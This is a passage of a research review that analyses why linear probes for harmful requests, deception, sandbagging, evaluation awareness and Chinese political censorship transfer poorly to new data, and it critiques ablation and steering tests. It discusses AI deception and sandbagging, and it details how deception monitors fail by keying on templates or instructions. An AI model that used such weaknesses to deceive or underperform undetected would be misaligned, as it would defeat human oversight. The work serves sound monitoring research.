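| Harmful training set | Held-out prompts, same datasets | HarmBench (all harmful) | AdvBench (all harmful) | Dolly (all harmless) |
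|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99.2–100 | 10.5–30.5 | 12.1–43.4 | 79.2–87.6 |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 98.8–99.4 | 0.0–7.5 | 0.4–15.2 | 89.0–95.2 |

HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful prompts, so a probe's accuracy on them is the share of prompts it flags. A score of 0 on HarmBench means that the probe flagged none of its prompts, which doesn't show that the probe learned harm backwards. A probe that called everything harmless would score 0 on both datasets and 100 on Dolly. Guessing would score 50 percent only if the guesser flagged half of all prompts.

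A probe's results on harmful prompts have to be compared with its results on harmless ones. The probe on Llama-3.1-8B trained with BeaverTailsEval flagged 41.7 percent of the harmful AdvBench prompts and 14 percent of the harmless Dolly prompts. If both kinds of prompt were equally common, it would be right 64 percent of the time. That is the best result any of the 14 probes achieved on either harmful collection, and the worst is 45 percent. Nine of the 14 flagged a smaller share of the harmful HarmBench prompts than of the Dolly prompts. A badly placed cut-off could explain why a probe misses harmful prompts, but it wouldn't normally make the probe flag harmless prompts more often than harmful ones.

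One likely reason is the form of the prompts. Alpaca consists mostly of commands, while the two harmful training sets consist mostly of questions. AdvBench and HarmBench, like Alpaca, are mostly commands. A probe that classified questions as harmful and commands as harmless would do very well on the held-out prompts but miss nearly all of AdvBench. This explanation is an inference, and it can't be complete, because Dolly also contains many questions and the probes flagged at most 21 percent of it.

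Wang and colleagues have more direct evidence that surface features were enough to produce the high held-out scores. Naive Bayes classifiers based on counts of single words, word pairs and word triples scored between 84 and 100 percent on the same held-out prompts, mostly above 95.

Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o rewrite harmful prompts as harmless ones with the same grammar and length. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes that scored at least 98.6 percent on the original data correctly classified only 8 to 37 percent of these rewrites as harmless. When GPT-4o paraphrased the AdvBench and HarmBench rewrites to change their form, accuracy rose to between 83 and 100 percent. The researchers conclude that the probes had learned "instructional patterns", meaning how the requests are phrased, rather than harm.

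The rewriting experiment has a flaw that may make the probes look worse than they are. One of the collections, MaliciousInstruct, has only 100 prompts. A 20 percent split would hold back about 20, so scores would come in steps of about 5 points, but the reported scores on its rewrites include 11, 17 and 32 percent. The test must therefore have included rewrites of prompts that the probe was trained on. Each of these differs by only a word or two from a harmful prompt the probe has memorized, and the probe could get it wrong for that reason alone, just as it can when random folds split a matched pair.

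The recovery after paraphrasing is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Paraphrasing removes the harmful phrasing, but it also makes the text less like the memorized prompts, and the HarmBench results showed that these probes tend to call unfamiliar text harmless anyway. Paraphrases of the original harmful prompts would have been a useful comparison, because a probe that recognizes harm should still flag them.

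Their test on XSTest doesn't have this problem. XSTest contains harmless questions with alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process", and the probes wrongly flagged 40 to 80 percent of them. This supports the claim that individual words trigger the probes.

Changing the probe or the layer didn't help much. A logistic classifier and a small neural network also reached 99 percent on held-out prompts but only 23 to 30 percent on the rewrites. Wang and colleagues also compared the first, middle and last layers of three models, training with BeaverTailsEval and testing on AdvBench. Held-out accuracy was at least 94 percent in every case, but accuracy on AdvBench never exceeded 46 percent.

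The paper also compares instruction-tuned models with their base models. Probes on the base models did equally well on held-out prompts (99.2 to 99.6 percent), so the high held-out scores don't depend on alignment training. They did equally badly on AdvBench (33 to 47 percent). By the paper's figures, two of the three base models transferred better, although the paper says the tuned models transferred slightly better.

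The probes' failures don't show that the models can't recognize harm. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models whether a prompt was safe, the models classified 96.5 to 99.8 percent of the AdvBench and HarmBench prompts correctly. The researchers attribute the failures to the probes not using that knowledge. However, a model that is asked "Is this safe?" can work out the answer while processing the question. The probe gets only the hidden state of the prompt without the question, and that state may not contain the answer in a form that lets a flat boundary separate harmful prompts from safe ones.

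### Deception

In 2025, researchers at Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, trained a probe on Llama-3.3-70B to distinguish deceptive from honest responses. They reported AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999, including on scenarios quite unlike the simple training data. Later studies, mostly on smaller models, have had much less success getting deception probes to transfer.

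A 2026 forum post describes an attempt to repeat the work on five smaller models, with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Each probe was trained on one of three Apollo datasets and tested on the other two. The datasets cover role-playing, insider trading and sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. Within a dataset, the models' average cross-validated AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91. Over the 30 cross-dataset tests, the average AUROC was 0.468.

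The worst results came from probes trained on role-playing and tested on sandbagging. Their AUROC was between 0.157 and 0.273, so they usually scored honest responses as more deceptive than deceptive ones. Unlike a score near 0 on HarmBench, this is a reversal, because the test set contains both classes. Flipping the sign of the scores would fix it, but knowing to do so requires labelled sandbagging examples. Even without these five tests, the mean AUROC over the remaining 25 would be only about 0.52.

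Llama-3.3-70B wrote all the responses, and the small models only read them. It isn't obvious that a 1-billion-parameter model reading another model's lie is in the same state as a model telling one.

The reversal may also disappear when the method changes. In a follow-up forum post, the same author averaged the hidden states over the last four tokens of each response instead of the whole response. For Llama-3.2-3B, AUROC from role-playing to sandbagging rose from 0.221 to 0.577. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, got 0.606 between the same two datasets on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.157 in the first post. They used a deeper layer and rescaled the states differently. Transfer was still poor in both cases.

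Within the sandbagging dataset, probes on every model in the first post scored 0.99 or more, even on the smallest. The follow-up suggests this may be because most of the deceptive answers respond to questions from a test of hazardous knowledge, while most of the honest ones respond to questions from a general exam. Classifying answers only by which test the question came from gives an AUROC of 0.946. A probe could therefore score nearly as high by recognizing the subject, though the author doesn't know whether the probes did this.

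Yoo and Skapars tested whether the hidden states lacked the information needed for transfer or the probe had failed to use it. They reduced each state to its 100 largest principal components, the directions in which the training states vary most. Probes trained directly on each new dataset, using only these components, reached 0.87 to 0.95 in cross-validation, so the hidden states did contain the information.

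They then trained the probe on role-playing again but let it use only a few components, adding at each step the one that helped most on labelled examples from the new dataset. With about 14 components, AUROC rose from 0.606 to 0.832 on sandbagging and from 0.706 to 0.929 on one of the insider-trading datasets. The probe still learned its weights from role-playing alone. It had done badly before because it also relied on components that separate honest from deceptive responses in role-playing but do little to separate them elsewhere.

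This method needs labels from the new dataset, which someone monitoring a model for unknown kinds of deception won't have. As a substitute, Yoo and Skapars had a language model describe each component and judge whether it was likely to generalize. That raised the insider-trading score to 0.881 but the sandbagging score only to 0.662.

Probes can also fail because of how researchers produce the training examples. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) used Apollo's method, which gives the model the same factual statement as its reply under two system prompts (standing instructions at the start of a conversation). One prompt tells the model to pretend to be honest, and the other to pretend to be deceptive. The probe learns to identify from the reply's hidden states which instruction the model received.

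They trained 2,000 such probes on Gemma-2-9B, varying the instruction pair, the facts, the layer and the tokens. The instruction pair explained 70.6 percent of the variance in the probes' AUROC, compared with 2.7 percent for the layer and 2.5 percent for the facts. On Llama-3.3-70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0 percent. These figures apply to the instructions used to train the probe, not those in the conversations it later monitors. The figures also depend on what was varied. The researchers wrote 57 new instruction pairs but tried only three layers, so a wider choice of layers might have explained more of the variance.

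With Apollo's default instructions, the probe's AUROC on ten deception datasets averaged 0.689 and ranged from 0.374 to 0.984. Probes trained on part of each dataset and tested on the rest reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. Natarajan and colleagues treat these near-perfect scores as the best performance a probe could achieve. This is right only if the datasets contain no shortcuts like the one in the sandbagging data.

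The researchers think the probes transfer poorly because deception comes in several kinds, each with its own kind of intent, so no single probe can detect them all. They wrote instructions for 16 types, including bluffing, concealment and white lies, and built a synthetic test set for each. The matching probe ranked among the top three in 8 of the 16 cases, compared with 3 expected by chance. This gives their view some support, but a probe may also pick up whatever else the two instructions change in the model's states. They found, for example, that the default probe often flagged innocent fiction, and that it also flagged a truthful answer about aircraft safety from a model playing a Boeing spokesperson.

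Choosing the best of these probes for each dataset raised the average AUROC from 0.689 to 0.797. The higher figure is optimistic because the same data was used to choose the probes and to score them, and it's still far below what probes reach within a single dataset.

Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, found much better transfer. Luikham gave Llama-3.1-70B two kinds of scenarios. Some included an instruction to deceive or be honest. Others only gave the model a reason to deceive, and another language model judged whether it had. Balanced accuracy below is the average of the accuracies on honest and deceptive responses, so guessing gives 50 percent.

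| Trained on | Tested on | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| instructed | instructed | 100% |
| spontaneous | instructed | 98.0% |
| spontaneous | spontaneous | 93.4% |
| instructed | spontaneous | 89.3% |

Probes trained on spontaneous deception transfer almost perfectly to instructed deception. Transfer from instructed to spontaneous deception matters more in practice, because instructed deception is easy to produce in bulk and spontaneous deception is what a monitor has to detect. Here the probe scored only 89.3 percent, even with the best combination of token positions that Luikham tried. The directions for the two kinds of deception had a cosine of about 0.5, against 0.011 for random directions, so they overlap but are far from identical.

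Transfer from instructed to spontaneous deception was much worse when the probe had to distinguish fabrication, omission and honesty. It recognized 99.5 percent of the honest responses but only 16 percent of the fabrications and 39 percent of the omissions. As with the harmful requests, the probe mostly put unfamiliar cases in the harmless class, which here was honesty.

Luikham tested a single model and generated all the scenarios with GPT-5 mini. The two settings are therefore probably more alike than datasets from different laboratories, and a shared template can help a probe transfer between them. The tested model was also much larger than those in the other studies and wrote the responses itself. Any of these differences could explain the better results.

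| Study | Model | AUROC within a dataset | AUROC on another dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 forum post | five models, 1–9 billion parameters | 0.88–0.91 | 0.47 on average |
| Yoo and Skapars | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.87–0.95 | 0.61–0.87 |
| Natarajan and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B | at least 0.993 on nine of ten | 0.37–0.98 |
| Luikham | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.98–1.00 | 0.92–1.00 |

Probes also scored poorly on new data in two further studies. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports an AUROC of at least 0.998 at every model size, but the first forum post cites cross-dataset values as low as 0.147 from the same study. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), five deception probes scored between 0.57 and 0.72 on unfamiliar data. With a cut-off that flags only 1 percent of honest responses, these probes would catch 2 to 8 percent of the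 deceptive ones.

### A feature that never varies in training

Most of these failures happen because some clue predicted the label in the training data but not in the new data. In a 2024 forum post, Sam Marks described a less obvious way for a probe to fail. Much of the useful criticism is in the comments below the post.

Marks wanted to refute another researcher's claim that if a language model linearly encodes two features, a and b, it will often also linearly encode "exactly one of a and b", even when it has no use for that combination. The claim is surprising because, if the four combinations of a and b are drawn as the corners of a square, the two "exactly one" cases are at opposite corners, and no line can separate them from the other two. The hidden states need an extra dimension to encode the combination linearly.

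He took true and false statements about the locations of cities, together with their negations, and put "Alice:" in front of half of them and "Bob:" in front of the rest. He then trained probes on the hidden states of Llama-2-13B. One probe had to detect whether a statement either began with "Alice" or contained "not", but not both. It was almost perfect on held-out statements, even though no one would expect a model to need this feature. Probes for the other combinations he tried were also almost perfect. The claim he had set out to refute was right, at least for this model and data.

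Suppose a researcher trains a probe to detect true statements, using only statements without negation. Let a be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let b be +1 for a negated statement and −1 otherwise. Let c be +1 if the statement is true or negated but not both, and −1 otherwise. In the simplest case, the hidden state is the three numbers (a, b, c).

| Statement | a | b | c | Score (a + c)/2 |
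|---|---|---|---|---|
| true, not negated (training) | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| false, not negated (training) | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| true, negated (new) | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| false, negated (new) | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the training data a and c are always equal, so the probe can't learn which of them is truth. A ridge probe penalizes squared weights, so it splits the weight evenly between them. It gives b no weight because b never varies. With a negligible penalty, the score is (a + c)/2, which is perfect on the training statements and on any held-out statements without negation. On negated statements c has the opposite sign to a, so they cancel and every score is 0.

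Marks pointed out that probes often do transfer, which would rarely happen if every change in a feature had this effect in full. In his experiment, a truth probe trained on "Alice" statements worked fine on "Bob" statements, but transfer from plain to negated statements was noticeably worse.

The main reply in the discussion was that combinations like c are much less prominent in the hidden states than basic features like a. If a has size 1 and c has size s, the score on a true negated statement is (1 − s²)/(1 + s²). This is 0.6 for s = 0.5 and 0.98 for s = 0.1, so the probe loses very little when c is small. Evidence from Llama-2-13B fits this: negation and the speaker's name lay along the first and third principal components of the states, while their combination only became visible from the sixth onward.

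But a new dataset usually changes many things at once. If k features that never varied in training all change, and the model encodes the combination of each feature with *a* at size s, the score becomes (1 − ks²)/(1 + ks²). With s = 0.5, four changes bring the score to 0 and a fifth makes it negative. With s = 0.1, it takes 100 changes to bring the score to 0. It is unknown whether real models encode enough of these combinations for this to matter.

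Another researcher tried the experiment on a different model, using product reviews and the same two names. The probes identified the name and the sentiment with more than 90 percent accuracy, but the "exactly one" combination with at most 75 percent. Even that result may overstate the evidence for an "exactly one" feature. According to another comment in the discussion, a probe can get about 75 percent without one by detecting "a or b", which agrees with "exactly one of a and b" in three of the four cases.

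Commenters also questioned whether the problem is new. In the training data c predicts the label perfectly, so it can be called an ordinary spurious clue. Marks agreed but thought such clues would be harder to remove, because a model may encode a great many combinations and nobody can list them all. Any one of them is simple to correct for. If half the training statements are negated, and truth is equally common in both halves, c no longer predicts truth and the probe gives it no weight.

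Role-playing dialogues are free-form, while the sandbagging responses answer multiple-choice questions, so a probe trained on one is trained on no examples in the other's format. Cancellation could contribute to the poor transfer between them, or even reverse the scores, but none of the deception studies above tests this. Shortcuts in the datasets are a simpler explanation.

### Do most probe studies stop at training accuracy?

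Frank says that they do, but he gives no count, and the studies in this section don't fit his description. Wang and colleagues and Natarajan and colleagues held back 20 percent of the data for their within-dataset scores. Luikham also used held-out data, and the first forum post used cross-validation. These are only a few studies, and several were designed to examine transfer, so they can't show what most researchers do.

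A more common mistake in safety research is to judge probes by their accuracy on data like the training data. Wang and colleagues write that earlier work on harmful requests mostly did this, found near-perfect accuracy and concluded that models reliably distinguish harmful from harmless prompts. Frank's warning about training accuracy does not cover this mistake, because a probe that scores 99 percent on held-out prompts easily passes the shuffled-label test.

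Frank's four-step scale has only one step for held-out data, which covers random held-out prompts, a held-out category and a new dataset. A probe can score 99 percent on random held-out prompts and fail almost completely on a new dataset, so a paper that claims this level of evidence should specify which test it used. Frank could make a modest start with his own probes by fitting them on his first set of political prompts and testing them on the 64 prompts he has already written for his second set.

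## How a probe can pass a held-out category test for the wrong reason

A probe that recognises a held-out category has found something that the categories share, but the test does not show what that is. Any property that separates the positive prompts from the controls in every category would let the probe pass.

The simplified model of hidden states from the earlier sections shows how little the score reveals. There, a shared part with a squared length of 1 separated political prompts from controls, and a prompt on a new topic scored 0.13. Suppose this shared part is really two parts at right angles, one for political sensitivity (squared length c) and one for being about China (squared length g). In training, every political prompt has both properties and every control has neither. With the other numbers unchanged, the score of a new prompt is

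(±40c ± 40g) / (40(c + g) + 261)

with a plus for each property the prompt has and a minus for each one it lacks.

| What the training topics share | New sensitive topic about China | Harmless question about China |
|---|---|---|
| only sensitivity (c = 1, g = 0) | 0.13 | −0.13 |
| mostly China (c = 0.25, g = 0.75) | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| only China (c = 0, g = 1) | 0.13 | 0.13 |

All three probes do equally well on the held-out topic. They differ only on the harmless question, which an ordinary held-out category test does not include.

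### What the six political topics have in common

All six of Frank's sensitive topics concern China, and the controls do not concern the Chinese Communist Party. The two sets may also differ in controversy, tone or stock phrases such as "the Chinese government". Leaving out one topic would not remove these differences, because the other five would still differ from the controls in the same ways. The paper does not print the prompts, so checking which differences are real requires reading the prompts in the released data.

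Running a word-count classifier on the same six folds would be an easy first check. In the Tiananmen fold, the word "Tiananmen" can't help the classifier, but it can still use words like "Chinese" and "government" that it learned from the other categories. If it scored close to the probe, that would show that shared vocabulary is enough to pass the test.

Frank's follow-up gives some evidence that the political direction responds to more than place names. At layer 16 of Qwen3-8B, Frank compared prompts that contain the same politically charged keyword. A prompt about tourism scored 6.2 and an openly political one scored 8.2. He gives no score for control prompts without the keyword, so the comparison is hard to interpret. If controls score near 0, the keyword and its associations account for about three quarters of the political prompt's score. If they score near 6, the tourism prompt scores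 about the same as a control and the direction mostly tracks politics.

In the same paper, Frank writes that the held-out test separates "genuine encoding from artifact", because political probes keep 91 to 100 percent accuracy while null probes drop to chance. But those null probes were trained on shuffled labels, not on unrelated topics such as food and technology.

A probe that separates food from technology would probably pass a held-out category test. A researcher could divide food into baking, fruit, restaurants and nutrition, and technology into phones, software, robots and batteries, then leave baking and phones out of the training data. Bread has more in common with fruit than with software, in the text and presumably in the hidden states too. The probe's success wouldn't suggest that anyone had trained the model to treat food specially. The held-out test shows that political content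 is a more coherent category than a random half of the prompts, but not that it is more coherent than food.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

If the held-out score measured something specific to censorship, it should be much higher in models that censor. In a human review of Chinese-language answers to sensitive questions, which covers four of Frank's models, it isn't:

| Model | Held-out category score | Propaganda framing | Accurate | Average slant (1 to 5) |
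|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.0 | 94% | 3% | 4.33 |
| Phi-4-mini | 99.0 | 9% | 34% | 1.83 |
| GLM-4-9B | 94.8 | 0% | 88% | 1.08 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 93.8 | 78% | 0% | 3.54 |

Qwen2.5-7B gives the Chinese government's version almost every time and Phi-4-mini, the Western comparison model, rarely does, yet their probe scores are the same. GLM-4 and DeepSeek-R1-7B differ by one percentage point on the probe and by 78 on propaganda. (Each row covers 32 answers. They appear to be 16 questions answered twice, once normally and once with an unrelated direction removed, so the sample is smaller than it looks.)

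Across all eight models with held-out scores, the rank correlation between the score and the average slant is about 0.63. With so few models, a correlation that strong arises by chance roughly one time in ten, and the best and worst probes differ by only about four prompts. There may be a weak relationship, but nobody could use the score to predict how a model will answer.

This fits Frank's view that detection is common and routing varies. It also narrows down what the six topics share, because Phi-4-mini must be able to detect it without training in Chinese censorship. General knowledge of China or of which subjects are controversial would be enough. Phi-4-mini does react to controversy. It evaded 59 percent of the questions in the review, and Frank reports that it refuses only provocative wordings, whereas the Chinese models also refuse some neutral ones.

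### One template for every topic

The same problem is easier to see in deception research, where researchers usually create the two classes by adding different instructions to the questions. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) collected an honest and a deceptive response from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for each of 12 facts from geography, 12 from science and 12 from history. The honest prompts were short, direct questions, while the deceptive prompts put the question inside a role-play that opened with an invitation to play "a fiction game".

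Nyoma trained a linear probe on each of three subjects and tested it on the other two. AUROC was 1.000 in all six transfers. Even in the final layer, which was the weakest, a probe trained on geography scored 0.965 on science.

A program that searched each prompt for the word "fiction" would also have scored 1.000 in all six. Nyoma concedes that the probe may have learned the template, and recommends training on one way of eliciting lies and testing on another. Nyoma does this later in the paper, with a bluffing game in which the model has to make the user believe something false.

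The bluffing experiment covers three small models from different families, so the probe needs inputs that mean the same thing in each model. Nyoma represents every hidden state by its cosines with the states of 48 neutral prompts and trains the probe on those 48 numbers. Between the two formats, AUROC averaged 0.873 within a model family and 0.821 across families. The drop from 1.000 isn't an exact measure of the template's effect, because the probe changed too. The scores are still well above chance, so the two formats have something in common. That could be deception, but it could also be the instruction to mislead someone, which both formats contain.

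A probe may also pass by detecting prompt length. In a version of the experiment with five languages, the deceptive prompts averaged 73 tokens and the honest ones 43. Nyoma padded the honest prompts with neutral filler to equalise the lengths, and a probe trained on English lies still scored 1.000 in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. This is good evidence that the probe didn't rely on length in this setting, but all five languages probably used the same role-play, in which case the probe could still have detected the template.

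With padded honest prompts, AUROC for transfer between the Qwen and SmolLM2 families stayed at 0.87 to 0.90. From Qwen to Phi-3 it fell from 0.96 to nearly 0, meaning the probe ranked the padded honest prompts as more deceptive than the lies. Nyoma found that the filler disturbs Phi-3's states unusually strongly, so the drop doesn't show whether length produced the original score.

### An instruction to lie, with or without a lie

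Varying the template doesn't remove the instruction to lie. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* separates that instruction from actual lying by checking the model's answers. It gave Google's Gemma 3 models factual questions under two system prompts, one asking for honest answers and one for deliberately false ones. In 29 to 41 percent of the cases labelled deceptive, the model gave the correct answer anyway.

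A probe that detected lies should have missed many of these cases. Instead, the AUROC hardly changed:

| Model | Model lied as instructed | Model answered correctly despite the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.000 | 0.998 |

The probe therefore detects that the model has been instructed to lie. The paper allows that it may instead detect an intention to deceive that the model then fails to carry out. Such an intention would be worth monitoring, but it would have to be present in nearly every case where the model told the truth. Recognition of the system prompt explains the scores without that assumption. Any researcher whose labels come from instructions can run the same check by sorting the test examples by what the model did.

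The paper also tests holding out styles of speech as a partial remedy. The original probe fell to chance (an average AUROC of 0.485) when the 27B model was asked to answer in styles such as those of a pirate, a robot or Shakespeare. A second probe, trained on normal answers plus four of the eight styles, averaged 0.983 on the other four.

Most of the recovery came from the second experiment's switch from layer 27 to layer 34, though the paper credits the varied training data. At layer 34, a probe trained without any added styles already averaged 0.921 on the same four styles, so the varied data contributed only about 0.06. Holding out styles also cannot show whether the probe detects anything beyond an instruction to lie, because every deceptive example in every style still came with one.

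### Directions that follow the wording

In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) measured how much the choice of prompts can change what a probe finds when it looks for evaluation awareness, meaning a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Researchers usually look for evaluation awareness by averaging the hidden states separately for prompts that announce a test and prompts that read like ordinary use, then taking the difference between the two averages as a direction.

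Noël wrote six phrases that announce a test and six that suggest ordinary use, and combined them into 36 pairs. Every pair framed the same task texts, so only the wording of the frame could differ. Two directions computed from the same pair, each on a separate half of the tasks, had a cosine of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs had an average cosine of about 0.37, which corresponds to an angle of 68 degrees.

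The high figure is partly a product of the design. The task text is the same on both sides, so it largely cancels in the subtraction, and a single task is enough to recover a pair's direction at a cosine of 0.99. The low figure is more important. In Noël's breakdown, 27 percent of the variance in the directions is common to all the wordings, 40 percent comes from how the test is announced and 32 percent from how ordinary use is suggested. The wordings therefore share something, but a direction built from one of them mostly reflects that particular wording.

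The choice of pair can reverse a conclusion. Two earlier studies disagreed about whether evaluation awareness rises or falls with model size. Across four Qwen2.5 models, Noël found a positive correlation with size for 21 of the 36 pairs and a negative one for 15. The correlations ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, which includes both published results. Correlations across only four models are erratic, but when Noël recomputed each pair's trend on separate halves of the test items, the trends largely agreed, so they reflect the wording and not just noise.

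More test prompts won't solve this. Noël estimates how reliably a study can rank models with

R = V_m / (V_m + V_mw/k + V_mi/n + V_r/(kn))

where k is the number of wordings and n the number of blocks of test items. V_m is the variance between models. V_mw and V_mi measure how much the differences between models depend on the wording and on the items, and V_r is what remains. R is 1 for a perfectly reliable ranking. For the usual design of one wording and one block, R is 0.018. Unlimited items raise it only to 0.021, but unlimited wordings raise it to 0.541. Reaching the conventional standard of 0.8 would take about nine wordings if models differ as much as the published studies imply, and would be impossible with the smaller differences that Noël measured. These figures rest on four models, so they are rough. Frank's comparison of GLM-4 with GLM-Z1 also uses a single set of prompts, so it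 has this weakness on top of the small number of errors.

Noël also tested how well meaningless directions would score. A 2026 study by Manek had released 204 prompt pairs, and Noël randomly flipped the sign of each pair's difference before averaging, so that the concept cancelled out. Across eight combinations of model and prompt format, the resulting directions averaged 70 to 116 percent of the published score. They scored this high partly because the score takes the best layer and ignores the sign. The test set also compares synthetic multiple-choice questions with real users' requests, which a word-count classifier can distinguish with an AUROC of 0.993, so almost any direction related to format will separate them to some extent.

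GLM-4 shows the same dependence with political prompts. The political direction's cosine with the harmful-request direction was 0.93 for Frank's first set of prompts and 0.16 for his second. These cosines correspond to angles of about 22 and 81 degrees, so the two political directions must be at least 59 degrees apart, with a cosine of at most 0.51. Frank's 95 percent interval for the second figure is −0.16 to 0.30, far below 0.93.

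In GLM-4, the first set of political prompts differed from its controls much as harmful requests differ from harmless ones. The cosine between the political and harmful directions was still 0.84 around layer 12, where GLM-4's held-out score was highest. Alarming or accusatory language in the sensitive prompts might explain this, and a probe that relied on such language could work across topics. In the second set, the controls are about as provocative as the sensitive prompts, and the overlap mostly disappears. This is an inference from one model, though. In the four other models Frank compared, the political direction was nearly at right angles to the harmful one even with the first set.

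### Crossing the topics with the templates

A stronger test holds out the template along with the topic. The researcher writes every topic in every template and includes both classes in each combination. For deception, that means role-plays in which the character tells the truth as well as ones in which it lies. To test one combination, the researcher trains only on prompts that share neither its topic nor its template. If accuracy is high when only the topic is new but falls when the template is new too, the probe was relying on the template.

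Frank's second set of prompts is nearly ready for this. Its 32 pairs cover eight topics at four levels of provocation, which is consistent with one pair for each combination. He could test on each pair after training on the 21 pairs that differ from it in both topic and level. That gives 42 training prompts, about as many as in his current folds. Noël's results suggest that anyone writing a new set should write more templates with fewer prompts in each.

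This design would still leave China on one side of every comparison. To remove it, the researcher can extend the earlier matched comparison questions to whole categories, some about China but harmless and others controversial but not about China. Four invented questions show what each possible probe would answer:

| Question | Probe for any political controversy | Probe for China | Probe for topics censored in China |
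|---|---|---|---|
| What happened in Tiananmen Square in June 1989? | positive | positive | positive |
| What happened to the Armenians in 1915? | positive | negative | negative |
| Which dishes is Sichuan known for? | negative | positive | negative |
| Which dishes is Tuscany known for? | negative | negative | negative |

A probe trained only on the first and last kinds of question could be any of the three. Questions of the middle two kinds can distinguish the three if they come from topics the probe has not seen. A researcher can use these questions only for testing, to find out what an existing probe has learned, or add some of them to the training controls so that neither China nor controversy predicts the label by itself.

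Even a probe that then gets all four right may not have found a concept of Chinese censorship in the model. It can give one point for China and one for controversy, and set its cut-off between one and two. The model would only have to represent the two properties separately, and the probe would combine them.

Running null categories through the same test can help here. The researcher could train a probe for controversial questions about Britain, using harmless questions about Britain and controversial questions about other countries as controls, and hold out one topic and template at a time. If the British probe did as well as the Chinese one on the same number of prompts, the model's general knowledge of countries and controversy would be enough to explain the Chinese probe's score.

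## Testing whether the model uses what the probe finds

A model can represent a concept that extends to new topics without using it to decide how to answer. Models are first trained to predict text, and representing that a passage is politically charged helps with that even if it doesn't affect how the model answers questions. To test whether the concept affects the answers, researchers have to change the hidden states while the model runs and see whether its answers change.

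### Removing a direction and adding one

Ablation removes a direction from the hidden states. If v is a direction of length 1, then h · v measures how far the state h extends along it, and the researcher replaces each state with

h′ = h − (h · v)v

Steering adds a multiple of the direction, with α setting the strength:

h′ = h + αv

Ablation removes the direction to test whether a behaviour depends on it. If refusal does, the model should stop refusing. Steering adds the direction to test whether it is enough to produce the behaviour. If it is, the model should start refusing harmless prompts.

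Both tests can mislead if the state contains the same information twice. In this invented example, which extends one of Jiang's, the hidden state is two numbers, both +1 for political prompts and −1 for controls. The probe uses only the first number. Four models share these states but have different rules for refusing:

| The model refuses if | Political prompt after ablation: (0, 1) | Control after steering with α = 3: (2, −1) |
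|---|---|---|
| the first number is positive | answers | refuses |
| the second number is positive | refuses | answers |
| the sum is positive | refuses | refuses |
| never | answers, as before | answers |

The probe is 100 percent accurate on all four models. The model that uses the second number to decide whether to refuse relies entirely on political sensitivity, yet neither steering nor ablation has any effect on it. In the model that adds the numbers, steering works but ablation doesn't.

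An intervention's effect can also mislead, because steering a model strongly enough in almost any direction disrupts it. Researchers therefore repeat the intervention with random or unrelated directions for comparison. *Representation Without Control* (2026) correctly argues that probing and steering together make a stronger test than either alone, but this combination doesn't include ablation.

### Frank's four levels of evidence

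Frank's scale puts these interventions above both kinds of probe score. The claims in the third column are narrower than some of his own.

| Level | Evidence | What a researcher may claim | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Training separability | a probe sorts the prompts it was fitted on | the two sets of hidden states differ | whether anything extends to new prompts |
| 2. Held-out category | a probe recognises a topic left out of its training | the topics share something a linear probe can read | what they share, and whether the model uses it |
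| 3. Causal intervention | changing the direction changes behaviour more than changing unrelated directions does | the behaviour depends on this direction, or responds to it | what the direction stands for, and whether the model has other routes to the same behaviour |
| 4. Failure analysis | the altered model's answers show what it has lost | the direction affects more, or less, than the intended behaviour | whether the damage comes from the direction or from the force of the intervention |

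Frank's fourth level is a useful addition because counting refusals doesn't show whether a model now answers the question or no longer processes it correctly.

### What happened when Frank removed the political direction

Frank computed a political direction by subtracting the average hidden state of control prompts from that of political prompts. To protect the model's other abilities, he also removed whatever the direction shared with mathematics, coding, reasoning, writing and safety. He reports that ablating this direction disrupted censorship in all four models he tested this way. Three (GLM-4, DeepSeek-R1-7B and Phi-4-mini) then gave mostly factual answers, while Qwen3-8B gave made-up ones.

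For the models other than Qwen3-8B, human raters coded 32 responses per condition. Frank pools the models and gives percentages, which convert to these counts:

| Response | No ablation | Political direction removed | Harmful-request direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 15 | 17 | 14 |
| Partly factual | 5 | 7 | 11 |
| Evasive | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Confabulated | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Not in these categories | 1 | 0 | 0 |

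The number of responses that were at least partly factual rose from 20 of 32 before ablation to 24 of 32 after it, and the number of accurate answers rose by two. Randomly splitting the 64 responses into equal halves would produce a difference of at least two accurate answers 80 percent of the time. Removing the harmful-request direction gave 25 responses that were at least partly factual, one more than removing the political direction. The panel suggests that ablation did these models little harm, but it is very weak evidence that ablation removed censorship, because the models showed little censorship before ablation.

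The evidence on refusals has a similar weakness. Frank writes that removing the political direction eliminated refusal in every model, while unrelated directions (sentiment, formality and random ones) changed the refusal rate by at most 8.3 percentage points. The last column below assumes that every refusal disappeared and treats each lost refusal as a coin toss, as in the earlier comparison of GLM-4 and GLM-Z1.

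| Model | Prompts | Refusals before ablation | Largest change from an unrelated direction | p if all refusals disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 72 | 17 | 2 | below 0.001 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48 | 6 | 3 | 0.03 |
| GLM-4-9B | 48 | 5 | 2 | 0.06 |
| Phi-4-mini | 48 | 3 | 4 | 0.25 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 48 | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |

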